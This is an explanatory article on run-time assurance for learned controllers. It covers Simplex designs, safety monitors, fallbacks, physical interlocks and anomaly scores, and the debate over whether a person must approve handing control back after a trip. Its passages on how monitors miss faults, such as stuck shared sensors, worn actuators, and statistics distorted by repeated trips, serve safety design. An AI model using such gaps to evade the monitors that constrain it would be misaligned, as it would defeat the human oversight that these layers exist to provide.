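# Returning control to an AI controller after a safety interlock has taken it away

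## Learned controllers, fallbacks and interlocks

A learned controller is a control program that engineers train from data instead of writing out rule by rule. Researchers have trained such controllers to fly aircraft, steer rovers and dose insulin, at least in simulation. They often perform better than simpler designs but are usually too complex to prove safe. Engineers therefore add a monitor, which checks the machine as it runs, and a fallback controller, a simpler program that takes over when the monitor detects a problem. Many plants also have a physical interlock, a hardware device that blocks or stops an action whatever the software commands. A controller has authority when its commands can reach the motors and valves, and a trip occurs when the monitor or the interlock takes that authority from the learned controller. A large literature covers how to trip in time. There is less agreement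 on whether the learned controller may resume by itself once conditions look safe or must wait until a person confirms that they are, and on who that person should be.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which the question of returning control to the AI would come up. A neural network must fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. The wingman, either a modified F-16 or a Learjet, carries a safety pilot and a test engineer. Its onboard safety system confines the experiment to part of what the aircraft can do and checks quantities such as angle of attack, load factor and airspeed against limits.

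Suppose the network rolls the aircraft too fast and exceeds a limit. The safety system switches the network off and the safety pilot takes over. A few seconds later the wings are level, the lead aircraft is at a comfortable distance, and every reading is back within its limit. In the planned test, people decide whether the network may fly again. A control room picks each manoeuvre, and the test engineer switches the network on for it. If nobody is on board, either someone on the ground must decide or someone must have written the decision into the software beforehand.

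### The path of a command

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. Many times a second, the learned controller reads the state of the plant (the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a rover or a pressure vessel) and computes a command. The monitor checks the state, and in many designs the command too, against a safety boundary. A switch then sends either the learned controller's command or the fallback's to the actuators. After a trip, the learned controller can go on computing, but its output has no effect on the plant.

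This layout is attractive because the safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without proving everything again. The fallback can also be crude. On the F-16, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a single recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g.

But a fallback can only rescue the plant from some states, which together make up the fallback's recoverable region. In an example from the same tutorial, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the fallback can still rescue the plant, so it often trips a plant that has come to no harm.

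Some designs use a filter instead of transferring all authority at once. The filter replaces the learned controller's command with the nearest command that keeps the plant safe, which may differ only slightly. The question of returning control hardly arises, because the learned controller is still steering most of the time. In the hypothetical flight test, a filter handles collision avoidance and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted airspace. The safety trips form a second layer outside the filter, and this outer layer is the one that can switch the learned controller off.

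A physical interlock acts further down the path, at the actuator. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a typical example from the oil and gas industry. A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure in a tank, and a logic unit compares the reading with a fixed setpoint above the alarm level. If the pressure exceeds the setpoint, the unit signals a solenoid valve, which changes position and causes a large shutdown valve to close.

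The interlock needs no model of the plant while it runs, because it only compares a reading with a preset limit. Engineers needed a hazard analysis to choose that limit. By contrast, a software monitor that predicts where an aircraft will be in five seconds depends on equations of motion, and an error in those equations shifts the safety boundary.

It also does not depend on the control computer. It has its own sensor, its own logic and its own solenoid, so a frozen control program cannot hold the valve open, and a spring closes the valve if the power fails. (Many safety systems of this kind do run on programmable controllers of their own. Where a plant needs a second, independent layer, Lundteigen mentions hardwired logic as one way to keep both layers from failing for the same reason.)

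Because an interlock is this simple, it usually covers one limit and carries no information about why the plant reached it. The valve closes when the learned controller has made an error, but also when an upstream pump has failed, the transmitter has detected an internal fault, or someone has cut the power. Lundteigen accepts more spurious trips as a consequence of putting safety before production. An interlock also cannot keep a system operating. Shutting down is the safe state for most oil and gas facilities, but an aircraft has to keep flying to an airport, so it needs a fallback controller.

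### Simplex and run-time assurance

The two-controller design comes from factory software, not machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted engineers to be able to replace control software while the plant kept running. They describe a research department that had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

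The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and let them vote. This did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new program had a bug, the whole system failed.

The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, ran a trusted safety unit beside new control software. The two could produce different outputs as long as both met the plant's safety requirements. The system first fed a new program live data and monitored its output without using it, then gave it control of the plant only after that output had settled. The developers demonstrated the architecture with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite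 the control program and put in any bugs they liked, and reported that control could get better but not worse.

The later name, run time assurance, came from aerospace. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) credits it to Barron Associates, a research contractor, and Lockheed Martin, which were working on advanced flight controls in about 2002. The approach was close to Simplex, and Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* lists Simplex as the starting point. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published a standard on the method for unmanned aircraft. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the standard's revision and traces the term "simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper, though the 1995 report already uses it.

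For most of this history, returning control after a fallback got little attention. Clark and colleagues ask the safe fallback mechanism to detect potential problems reliably and to switch to something that keeps the system safe, but they do not ask it to return control afterward. Nagarajan and colleagues say only that returning control may be desirable once the system is back in its normal region. This is understandable because the design started with factory upgrades, where the untrusted part was a new program on trial. If it failed, the old program was still there and the engineers could take the time to fix the new one. Returning control matters more when a learned controller is supposed to do the job every day, because the system performs worse for as long as it runs on the fallback.

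### A rover with numbers

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network as the untrusted program and directly addresses returning control to it. One test case is a simulated rover simple enough that the arithmetic fits on one line.

The rover is a disc 0.1 m in radius that has to reach a target in a field of twelve round obstacles. It has 32 distance sensors around its rim, each with a range of 2 m. It can travel at up to 0.8 m/s and brake at up to 1.6 m/s², so it can stop from top speed in 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 s, or five control steps of 0.1 s each. It travels v²/2a = 0.64 / 3.2 = 0.2 m while stopping. At half the speed, the stopping distance falls to a quarter, 0.05 m. The designers also want the rover to stay at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, a separate quantity that happens to equal the stopping distance from top speed.

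The learned controller is a small neural network that the group trained by trial and error, rewarding it for reaching the target and penalising it for commands that would cause a trip. It outputs an acceleration in each of two directions. The fallback brakes as hard as it can until the rover stops. It then randomly picks a heading that the sensors show to be safe, turns the rover, and drives off slowly enough, or far enough from obstacles, that it can always stop again. The fallback includes these later steps because braking alone would keep the rover safe but leave it parked beside the obstacle.

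The simulated rover has no physical interlock, but an interlock for it could be a relay that applies the brakes whenever any sensor reads less than 0.4 m. At top speed, the rover would stop with 0.2 m to spare. But the relay would also stop a rover moving at 0.1 m/s, which needs only 3 mm to halt. Once the rover had stopped, the reading would still be below 0.4 m, so the relay would keep the brakes on and the rover could not back away until somebody lifted it clear or overrode the relay. A software monitor that takes speed into account avoids both problems if its figures for speed and braking are right.

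### Latched and unlatched designs

What happens when the cause of a trip disappears depends on whether the design has a latch. In an unlatched design the fallback has authority for exactly as long as the trip condition holds. Write x for the state of the plant, T(x) for the trip condition, d for the learned controller's command and b for the fallback's. The command u that reaches the actuators is then

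u = b if T(x) is true, and u = d otherwise.

The rule keeps no record of past interventions, so the network regains control of the wheels as soon as the rover has slowed enough for T(x) to become false. This may happen perhaps a tenth of a second after the network lost control, and the network may then steer toward the same obstacle again.

A latched design records which controller has authority. The record changes from "learned" to "fallback" when T(x) becomes true, and it changes back only when a separate release condition is met, not merely when the cause disappears. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues mention several release conditions: the fallback has been in control for a fixed time, the plant has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has assessed the problem and given control back. Some latched systems require a reset first, such as restarting the computer under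 an operator's supervision.

A timer can release a latch with nobody present, so a latched system is not necessarily manual. Auto GCAS, for example, is latched but releases automatically: it holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, then gives back control. The argument over who should restore a learned controller is mostly about the release condition and only slightly about whether to have a latch at all.

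### Three acts that look like one

After a trip, the plant becomes safe, someone or something resets the latch, and the learned controller regains authority. On an oil platform these three steps are visibly separate. The valve closes and the pressure falls, and later, during restoration and start-up, an operator resets the safety function. The reset permits a restart but doesn't start anything, and the controller is put back in charge separately. In the rover's software, all three steps can happen in one line of code within a single control step, which makes it easy to treat evidence that the system becomes safe as evidence for returning authority to the controller.

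The evidence that the plant is safe comes from measurements of it, such as the rover's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. One good reading is not enough, because safety in this field means that the plant will stay within its limits from then on under whichever controller is operating it. A rover at rest on level ground easily meets that test, but an aircraft in level flight meets it only while a competent pilot or controller is flying it.

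Resetting the latch calls for evidence about the cause of the trip and about the protective equipment, such as whether the pressure has dropped below the setpoint, whether the transmitter is healthy, and whether the valve will close again. Self-tests catch most dangerous faults in a safety controller, but Lundteigen notes that they often catch none of those in shutdown valves. A panel with no fault indications may therefore be very weak evidence that the valve works, so operators have to rely on regular physical tests.

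Before the learned controller regains authority, there has to be evidence about what it will command next from the current state, with the obstacle still in front of it. A steady plant provides almost no such evidence. A rover that has stopped 0.2 m from an obstacle has shown that its brakes and its fallback work. If a flaw in the network sent the rover towards the obstacle, that flaw is still there unless someone has retrained the network. Alternatively, a bad sensor reading may have caused a nuisance trip, in which both the plant and the controller were sound. The rover would be stopped in either case, so the stop can't show whether the network was at fault.

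An interlock can prevent a crash and still return control to a pilot who is unfit to fly. In May 2016, Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a turn at nearly 9g and was diving towards the Arizona desert. Hobbs and colleagues list among the system's requirements that the recovery should end as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. That condition concerns only the flight path, so in a case like this one the pilot could still be unconscious when the system returns control. The designers chose it because they ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and pilots' acceptance of the system depended on that order. Whether an interlock should defer as much to a neural network is a separate question.

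### The main views

One view is that a tripped learned controller should stay off until a person has investigated the trip and restored it. The opposite view is that authority should return automatically as soon as the system passes a return condition, a test that its designers fixed in advance. Compromise designs allow a limited number of automatic returns, or return authority in stages, and call for a person when those run out or fail. Phan and colleagues would return control automatically but retrain the network while the fallback is in control, so the controller that resumes is not quite the same as the one that tripped. Those who want a confirmer, a person or body that must approve the controller's return, disagree about whether it should be the operator on shift, an engineer who knows the controller, or somebody independent of both.

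## How a monitor decides to take control away

What we can learn from a trip depends on what the monitor was checking. Some monitors check a safety boundary by calculating whether the learned controller's next command would take the plant into a state from which the fallback controller can't recover. Others compute an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the controller's inputs, internal signals or outputs are, and trip when the score is too high. A plant can have both kinds of monitor.

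### The safety boundary

Write x for the state of the plant, d for the learned controller's command and f(x, d) for the state one control step later. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the plant never leaves while the fallback is in command. The monitor must trip whenever

f(x, d) ∉ R,

where ∉ means "is not in". Nothing in this rule stops the monitor from tripping at other times too. Engineers can rarely work out R exactly for a complicated plant, so they use a smaller region that they can prove safe and accept that the monitor will trip a little early.

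Monitors usually carry out the check in one of three ways. The one that takes the least computation is to shrink the region beforehand. Engineers calculate the furthest that any command could move the plant in one step, and pull the boundary of R inward by that much. The monitor then only has to check whether x is inside the smaller region. Because it doesn't use d, it takes control from a controller that is already braking just as readily as from one that is accelerating.

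A monitor can instead simulate one step with the command d and test whether the resulting state is in R. This is more precise, but it needs a model that predicts a single next state. Where wind, friction or sensor error makes the next state uncertain, the monitor can compute the reachable set, which contains every state that could follow, and trip if any of them lies outside R. A more uncertain model makes this set larger, so the monitor trips earlier.

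### The rover's trip distance

For their rover, Phan and colleagues simulate one step of 0.1 s and compare the smallest sensor reading in the simulated state with a required clearance:

clearance = 0.2 m + v²/2a + 0.01 m.

The first two terms are the designers' safety margin and the stopping distance. The last allows for an obstacle protruding by up to a centimetre into the gap between two sensors' lines of sight. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the clearance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m. At half that speed it is 0.26 m, and at 0.1 m/s it is about 0.21 m.

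Suppose the rover is travelling at top speed with an obstacle 0.48 m straight ahead. If the network commands a constant speed, the rover will cover 0.08 m in the next step and have 0.40 m left. The monitor trips because the rover needs 0.41 m at that speed. If the network commands full braking, the rover will slow to 0.64 m/s and have 0.408 m left. It needs only 0.338 m at that speed, so the network keeps control. A monitor with a shrunken region would trip in both cases, because its limit at top speed is 0.41 + 0.08 = 0.49 m whatever the command. If the speed sensor could also read 5% low, a monitor using reachable sets would have to allow for a true speed of 0.84 m/s, and it would trip on the constant-speed command at about 0.51 m.

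These figures are only as accurate as the model. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the rover would need 0.4 m to stop from top speed. A monitor still set for dry ground might trip at a reading of 0.41 m. The margin would then prevent a collision, but the rover would stop only a centimetre from the obstacle.

A monitor that trips early may take control from a learned controller that would have corrected itself. Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, measured how early their monitor trips. They tested it on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator, where the voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV.

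Some monitors use a barrier certificate to describe the recoverable region. This is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the fallback is in control. The monitor estimates what h will be after one step and subtracts the largest error the estimate could contain. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so close to its permitted limits that it could cross them within the step. This avoids the slow computation of the reachable set.

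One test replaced the learned controller with a dummy that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor tripped at 0.4921 kV on average, 0.46% below the 0.4944 kV limit and about three control steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed it. A search of 100,000 starting states also found five that led the trained network to issue an unsafe command. The network violated the limit from all five when it ran alone, and the monitor prevented every violation. It needed no information about why the network had gone wrong, because a boundary check depends only on the state a command would produce.

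### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

The checks so far require a verified fallback, because without one there is no recoverable region to test against. Verifying the fallback is too difficult for many plants. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement and checks the fallback's plan while the plant is running.

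At each step the learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback adds commands to follow it, making a plan that ends somewhere safe. For a car, that might mean stopping at the side of the road. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan would keep the plant safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and the plant carries out the learned controller's command. If the plan fails the check, the monitor discards it, and the plant carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

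The plant starts with a safe plan stored, and the monitor replaces the stored plan only with another safe one, so there is always a safe plan to follow, however bad the two controllers are. This safety proof depends on an accurate model of the plant and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that other researchers had designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 ft of each other, inside the 500 ft that counts as a near mid-air collision. With the run-time check, the closest approach was 1,602 ft, above the required 1,500 ft. The check also interfered less. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they turned the aircraft away so early that the closest pair stayed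 5,342 ft apart, compared with 1,600 ft with the check.

A trip in this design is harder to interpret. The monitor rejects a plan if the learned controller's command was dangerous, the fallback failed to find a good continuation, or the calculation ran out of time. Anyone judging whether the learned controller was at fault has to find out which of these happened.

### Anomaly scores

To set a boundary, engineers need a model of the plant and a definition of an unsafe state. They may have neither for a robot arm that folds rope or plugs in cables, guided by camera images. But they can record successful runs and measure how far a new run departs from them.

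The score can come from several places. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two measures. The first is how unfamiliar the camera images and joint positions are to the learned controller. The second is how scattered the controller's movements are when it generates many possible next movements from the same images, since a controller that can no longer follow the task tends to produce movements with no clear pattern. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to split the controller's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as the gripper being about to close.

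The monitor trips when its score exceeds a threshold, which engineers usually set by a method called conformal prediction. Suppose they record seven good runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of the seven. If an eighth good run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eight, so it has a one in eight chance (12.5%) of exceeding the threshold and causing a nuisance trip. To reduce nuisance trips to 1% of good runs by the same method, engineers would need to record 99 good runs.

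In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on data from a real two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. They used seven normal runs to set the threshold, aiming for at least 85% of normal runs to pass without raising an alarm. On other runs, the monitor correctly classified 87.9% of the normal ones and 95.1% of the failures, most of which were dropped cables. The test had only seven normal runs and nine failures, and the figure for normal runs varied by 17 percentage points depending on which runs set the threshold. A technician was steering the robot remotely, so the result is evidence about the monitor but not about any learned controller.

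Such a threshold guarantees only a limit on how often the monitor will trip during a good run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee the monitor will detect a failure, because the threshold was set without using any failures. The guarantee also holds only while conditions stay the same, and Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators work can all invalidate it.

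A monitor's own interventions can also invalidate its threshold. In the simulated robot tasks in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), the score should have exceeded the threshold 10% of the time, but on ordinary runs it did so 15.6% of the time. When a high score also made the robot replan more often, the figure rose to 33.3%, because the extra replanning happened in exactly the situations where scores were high. A system that keeps tripping and resuming could distort its statistics in the same way, and then the nuisance-trip rate from the original test would no longer apply.

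### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) gives the example of a fly landing on the robot's table. The scene is new, so the score rises, but the robot can carry on. But robots also often fail in ordinary scenes because an object slips or small errors build up, as *EqC* (2026) notes in its work on robots that go on learning after deployment. It concludes that a takeover should depend on whether the controller is failing at the task, not on whether the scene looks unfamiliar.

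Rolland and colleagues add a second check to address this. When the score exceeds its threshold, a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, compares the current image with one from a successful demonstration and judges whether the difference matters. In a soldering task on a real robot, this removed some of the false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. The first stage was also far from perfect. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, was 87% for soldering and 70.5% on a broader set of real household and industrial tasks. Guessing would give 50%.

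Römer and colleagues' monitor trips only when both of its scores are high. Across three simulated tasks and two on real robots, it caught 91% of failures and tripped in 35% of successful runs. When either score was enough to trip it, the monitor caught every failure but also tripped in 95% of successful runs. Requiring both scores and setting a stricter threshold, it caught 72% of failures and tripped in 16% of successful runs.

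The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs of which 20 would fail. The failure rate of 2% is an assumption for illustration.

| Rule | Failures caught | Failures missed | Nuisance trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either score high | 20 | 0 | 931 |
| Both scores high | 18 | 2 | 343 |
| Both scores high, stricter threshold | 14 | 6 | 157 |

Under the middle rule, 18 of the 361 trips (5%) are real. If half of all runs failed, 72% of the same monitor's trips would be real. So a single trip is weak evidence against a learned controller that rarely fails, even when the monitor catches most failures. An everyday plant should have fewer false trips than the table suggests, because Römer and colleagues deliberately altered many of their test scenes, and the monitor tripped on some successful runs in those scenes.

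### Persistence and voting

Two older ways to reduce nuisance trips apply to boundary checks as well as to anomaly scores. The monitor of Ahmed and colleagues trips only after the score has stayed above its threshold for several camera frames in a row, three in their illustration. Römer and colleagues add up the scores over a short window of recent steps. When they used only the current step, the monitor flagged most of the successful runs.

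Suppose a sensor on the rover gives a false low reading once in every 1,000 checks. At ten checks a second, that causes a nuisance trip every 100 seconds on average. If the monitor needs three low readings in a row to trip, and the errors are independent, a nuisance trip will happen about once in three years. The two extra checks take 0.2 s, during which a rover at top speed travels 0.16 m, so the designers would have to raise the trip distance from 0.41 to 0.57 m to keep the same margin. But errors are often not independent, because a cause such as a smear on the sensor will still be there at the third check.

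The other method is voting. Suppose three sensors each miss a real danger 1% of the time and give a false alarm equally often. If any one of them can trip the plant, missed dangers fall to one in a million but false alarms rise to about 3%. If all three must agree, the figures are reversed. If two out of three are enough, both rates are about 0.03%, which is why designers like this arrangement. These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent, but three identical sensors in the same fog are likely to be wrong together.

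### What the aircraft standard requires

A monitor may not work everywhere that the learned controller does. The aircraft standard ASTM F3269 addresses this through a concept called coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the designers first write down the full range of conditions in which they want the learned controller to operate, such as its range of speeds. Every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable fallback, and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe from that point. Where either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the learned controller to operate there.

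The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) defines coverage as the part of the operating range where both a monitor and a fallback exist. A person may serve as the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor and the fallback need the level of assurance required for the learned controller's job, so an aircraft cannot rely on a low-assurance monitor for a safety-critical function.

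One example is a German Aerospace Center study of low-flying cargo drones. If a drone leaves its permitted area, the safety system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. Ending a flight is an acceptable fallback over empty fields but not over a town, so this fallback would not cover flight over a town even if the monitor never missed a fault.

Coverage requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour, and an anomaly monitor whose threshold is based only on good runs isn't guaranteed to do so. Designers who want to rely on one would need separate evidence from real or staged failures across the operating range.

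The 2017 edition also told manufacturers to minimise nuisance trips because they undermine users' confidence. It treated repeated trips in a single mission as a possible sign that the learned controller was not working properly. The 2021 edition replaced the list of design principles that contained both points.

### A learned controller in Google's data centres

Most of the results above come from simulations or laboratory robots. An early industrial case is the cooling of Google's data centres, which Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, a cloud system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence, chose the best of the rest, and sent it to the data centre,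 where the local control system checked it again against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the learned controller violated a safety constraint, the plant automatically failed over to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes in the cooling. Conventional rules were available as a backup, and operators could leave AI control at any time. Google also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings than the plant allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The savings still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao do not say how many failovers occurred, or who or what put the learned controller back in charge after one.

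Little recent information is public. Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls Google's machine learning the most visible deployment of its kind in the industry and credits it with a 40% cut in cooling energy beginning in 2016. Gamble and Gao report that the 2016 system only made recommendations, which human operators carried out. The 40% figure is therefore not evidence of how well a learned controller performs with direct authority, let alone how it behaves after losing it.

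### What a trip leaves on record

When the rover's monitor trips, Phan and colleagues' system stores the state, the command the network proposed, the state the simulation predicted, and a penalty for use in retraining. For the constant-speed command in the earlier example, the record would show a rover at 0.8 m/s with 0.48 m ahead of it and a predicted reading of 0.40 m. An engineer can replay this and confirm that the command would have broken the rule. The record cannot show why the network chose the command, or whether the obstacle was really there. The record from a monitor with a shrunken region may explain even less, since that monitor can trip without examining any command.

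An anomaly monitor may record only a score and the time it crossed the threshold, which shows that something was unusual but not what. Newer designs record more. Rolland and colleagues store a heatmap of the part of the image that raised the score, along with a written explanation from the vision-language model. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a monitor that separates known types of failure from anomalies that match none of them. This distinction could help decide who should look at a trip, because an operator may have instructions for a known failure but will probably need an engineer for an unknown one.

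Ahmed and colleagues record which named features contributed most to the alarm. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, a video cannot show whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If the feature for closing was active but the feature for being near the bowl was not, the monitor reports an early decision to close. A person would want this kind of evidence before giving control back, but it is an interpretation of the network's activity and could be wrong.

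The record has to come from the time of the trip, because later readings can be misleading. In one of Ward and colleagues' runs, the anomaly score climbed as the robot fumbled with a cable and dropped it. Once the cable was out of the cameras' view, the score fell back to normal.

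## The view that a person must restore the learned controller

In the dropped-cable run, a system with automatic return could have handed control back to the learned controller as soon as the anomaly score recovered. Some engineers want a person to restore the learned controller instead, because whatever caused a trip may still be there after the readings return to normal. They would keep the controller off until somebody has looked into what happened and decided to switch it back on.

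### Early Simplex

Some of the first Simplex designs worked this way. Phan and colleagues report that the designs in papers by Seto and others from 1998 and 1999 disabled any controller that proposed an unrecoverable action until someone re-enabled it by hand. These designs were still used for industrial upgrades. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the architecture on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which chipmakers use to lay thin films on wafers.

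Polze, Plakosh and Wallnau (1997), in *A Study in the Use of CORBA in Real-Time Settings*, describe a similar rule. The Simplex decision module checks each controller's output. If the output is missing or outside the valid range, the module treats the controller as faulty and stops using it. Their diagram shows a complex controller, a baseline controller and a safety controller, so the module can switch to another ordinary controller before it resorts to the safety controller.

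Sha and colleagues applied the idea to whole computers. In their three-computer version, one computer, the leader, controls the plant while the other two check that it stays within the plant's requirements. If they find a violation, they remove the leader and one of them takes over, all within twice the longest sampling period in the group (0.2 s if that period is 0.1 s). The two remaining computers then continue as a pair. Sha and colleagues prove that this reduction from three computers to two happens automatically. They say the group can also return to three when needed, but mention no automatic trigger for it.

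The rule caused little disruption in these settings because the plant could keep running on its old program. More recent descriptions of Simplex often drop the rule. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where the high-performance controller may be a learned one, the decision module can switch to the fallback when the controller's actions may be unsafe and back again when the system is safe and stable. That condition requires the system to be in a good state but doesn't require the controller to be fit to resume. Anyone who wants to keep the older rule for a controller that does the job every day needs a better reason than that waiting does little harm.

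### How much a trip proves

The argument usually starts from the claim that a trip is evidence that something was wrong. With a boundary monitor this evidence is often strong, because the record can show a particular unsafe command. Phan's group had trained the rover's network to avoid such commands, so each one occurred in a state where the training had failed. A network that computes its command only from the current readings will also repeat that command whenever it gets the same readings.

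The claim is much weaker with an anomaly monitor, or with a boundary monitor that ignores the learned controller's command. But the case for a person doesn't need every trip to prove a fault. It needs the remaining risk to be large enough to justify the wait. Let q be the probability that a fault is still present after the trip, m the chance that the monitor and fallback will fail to contain it next time, H the harm if they fail, c the chance that a person would find and remove the fault, and W the cost of waiting for that person. Waiting is worthwhile if

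c × q × m × H > W.

Suppose that q is 5%, m is one in 1,000 and c is one half. Their product is 0.000025, so losing an hour of production is worthwhile only if the accident would cost more than 40,000 hours of production, or about four and a half years of output. If q is 50% and m is one in 100, the figure falls to 400 hours. An accident at a chemical reactor could easily cost more than either figure, but a warehouse rover that might dent a shelf probably wouldn't reach even the lower one.

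Phan and colleagues reply to this argument that the choice of return condition does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the learned controller resumes and will trip again if necessary. In their design m is zero, so no value of q can justify waiting. A poor return condition could make the rover switch back and forth between controllers, but could not cause a collision.

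The reply is correct as long as the monitor's model is right and its sensors and the fallback are working. Defenders of a manual return can answer that some trips are the first sign that one of these has failed.

### A cause that outlasts its symptom

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, and that the original Simplex design may then not work. Engineers calculate the recoverable region from the plant's behavior at the time. If an actuator has since weakened, the plant can be inside that region and still be unrecoverable.

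Suppose wear has halved the rover's braking strength. As on the wet floor described earlier, the rover stops from top speed a centimetre from the obstacle, instead of the intended 0.21 m. The fallback then turns it and drives it slowly into open space, where its speed and distance would satisfy any return condition based on the plant's state, so the learned controller resumes. If the brakes then wear a little further, to 0.75 m/s², the rover needs 0.64 / 1.5 = 0.43 m to stop from top speed. The monitor still trips at 0.41 m, so the rover hits the obstacle.

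A technician who found the rover a centimetre from an obstacle would probably have checked the brakes. A few lines of code could also detect the problem by comparing the predicted stopping distance with the actual one, since the system has both. Wang and colleagues take the software approach. They add an uncertainty monitor, whose output can trigger a switch even when the usual boundary check does not, and a fallback that tolerates some physical failures. Such software covers only the failures its designers thought of, but a person may notice something else, such as a smell of burning or a puddle under the machine.

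Repeated trips also reduce the protection that a physical interlock offers. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries and chemical works, requires designers to state how often they expect each safety function to be needed, and why (2003 edition, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety*, 2009). If designers assume that a valve will be needed once a year, and it fails to close one time in 100, they would expect an accident about once a century. If a faulty controller keeps resuming control and the valve has to close every month, the expected interval falls to about eight years, even though the valve is as reliable as before.

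### Who judges the controller's fitness

Another argument for involving a person is that a system which has just misjudged a situation should not judge whether it is fit to resume. In this form, the argument does not apply to most Simplex designs, because the monitor decides when the learned controller resumes, and the monitor's decision to take control away was correct, or at least cautious.

The objection is stronger when the controller and the return condition use the same instruments. For example, a tank may have two pressure transmitters. The learned controller uses one that has stuck at a normal value, so it keeps pumping. The interlock uses the other and trips. If the return condition uses the stuck transmitter, it will be met while the tank is still close to its limit, and the learned controller will be restored too early.

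IEC 61511 deals with the same weakness in the trip itself. Under the edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, a plant may not use one device for both control and safety if the device's failure would upset the control and so create a need for the safety function. The standard allows an exception if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Designers must also look for causes that could defeat two layers at once, and the standard gives the example of material that could plug both a relief valve and a sensor.

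These clauses support having an independent judge, but the judge doesn't have to be human. Sha and colleagues' two voting computers are separate from the leader they remove. A return condition with its own sensor and program would be more independent than an operator who reads the stuck transmitter's value off a screen.

### People near the machine, and evidence at the scene

People tend to approach a machine that has stopped. If a robot arm jams, an operator may reach in to free the part. If the learned controller then resumes because the arm's joint readings look normal, the arm can move while the operator's hand is still inside. Even a controller with no faults poses this danger, since an otherwise correct command can injure someone who arrived after the machine stopped.

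This argument applies only where people can reach the machine, so it has little bearing on an aircraft in flight. It also calls for a check of the surroundings, which a presence sensor can sometimes make, and an operator who confirms that the area is clear learns nothing about the network. But a less obvious form of the danger exists on machines that never stop. The rover's fallback drives slowly near obstacles. People working nearby may get used to that speed, and will have no warning when the learned controller takes over and accelerates.

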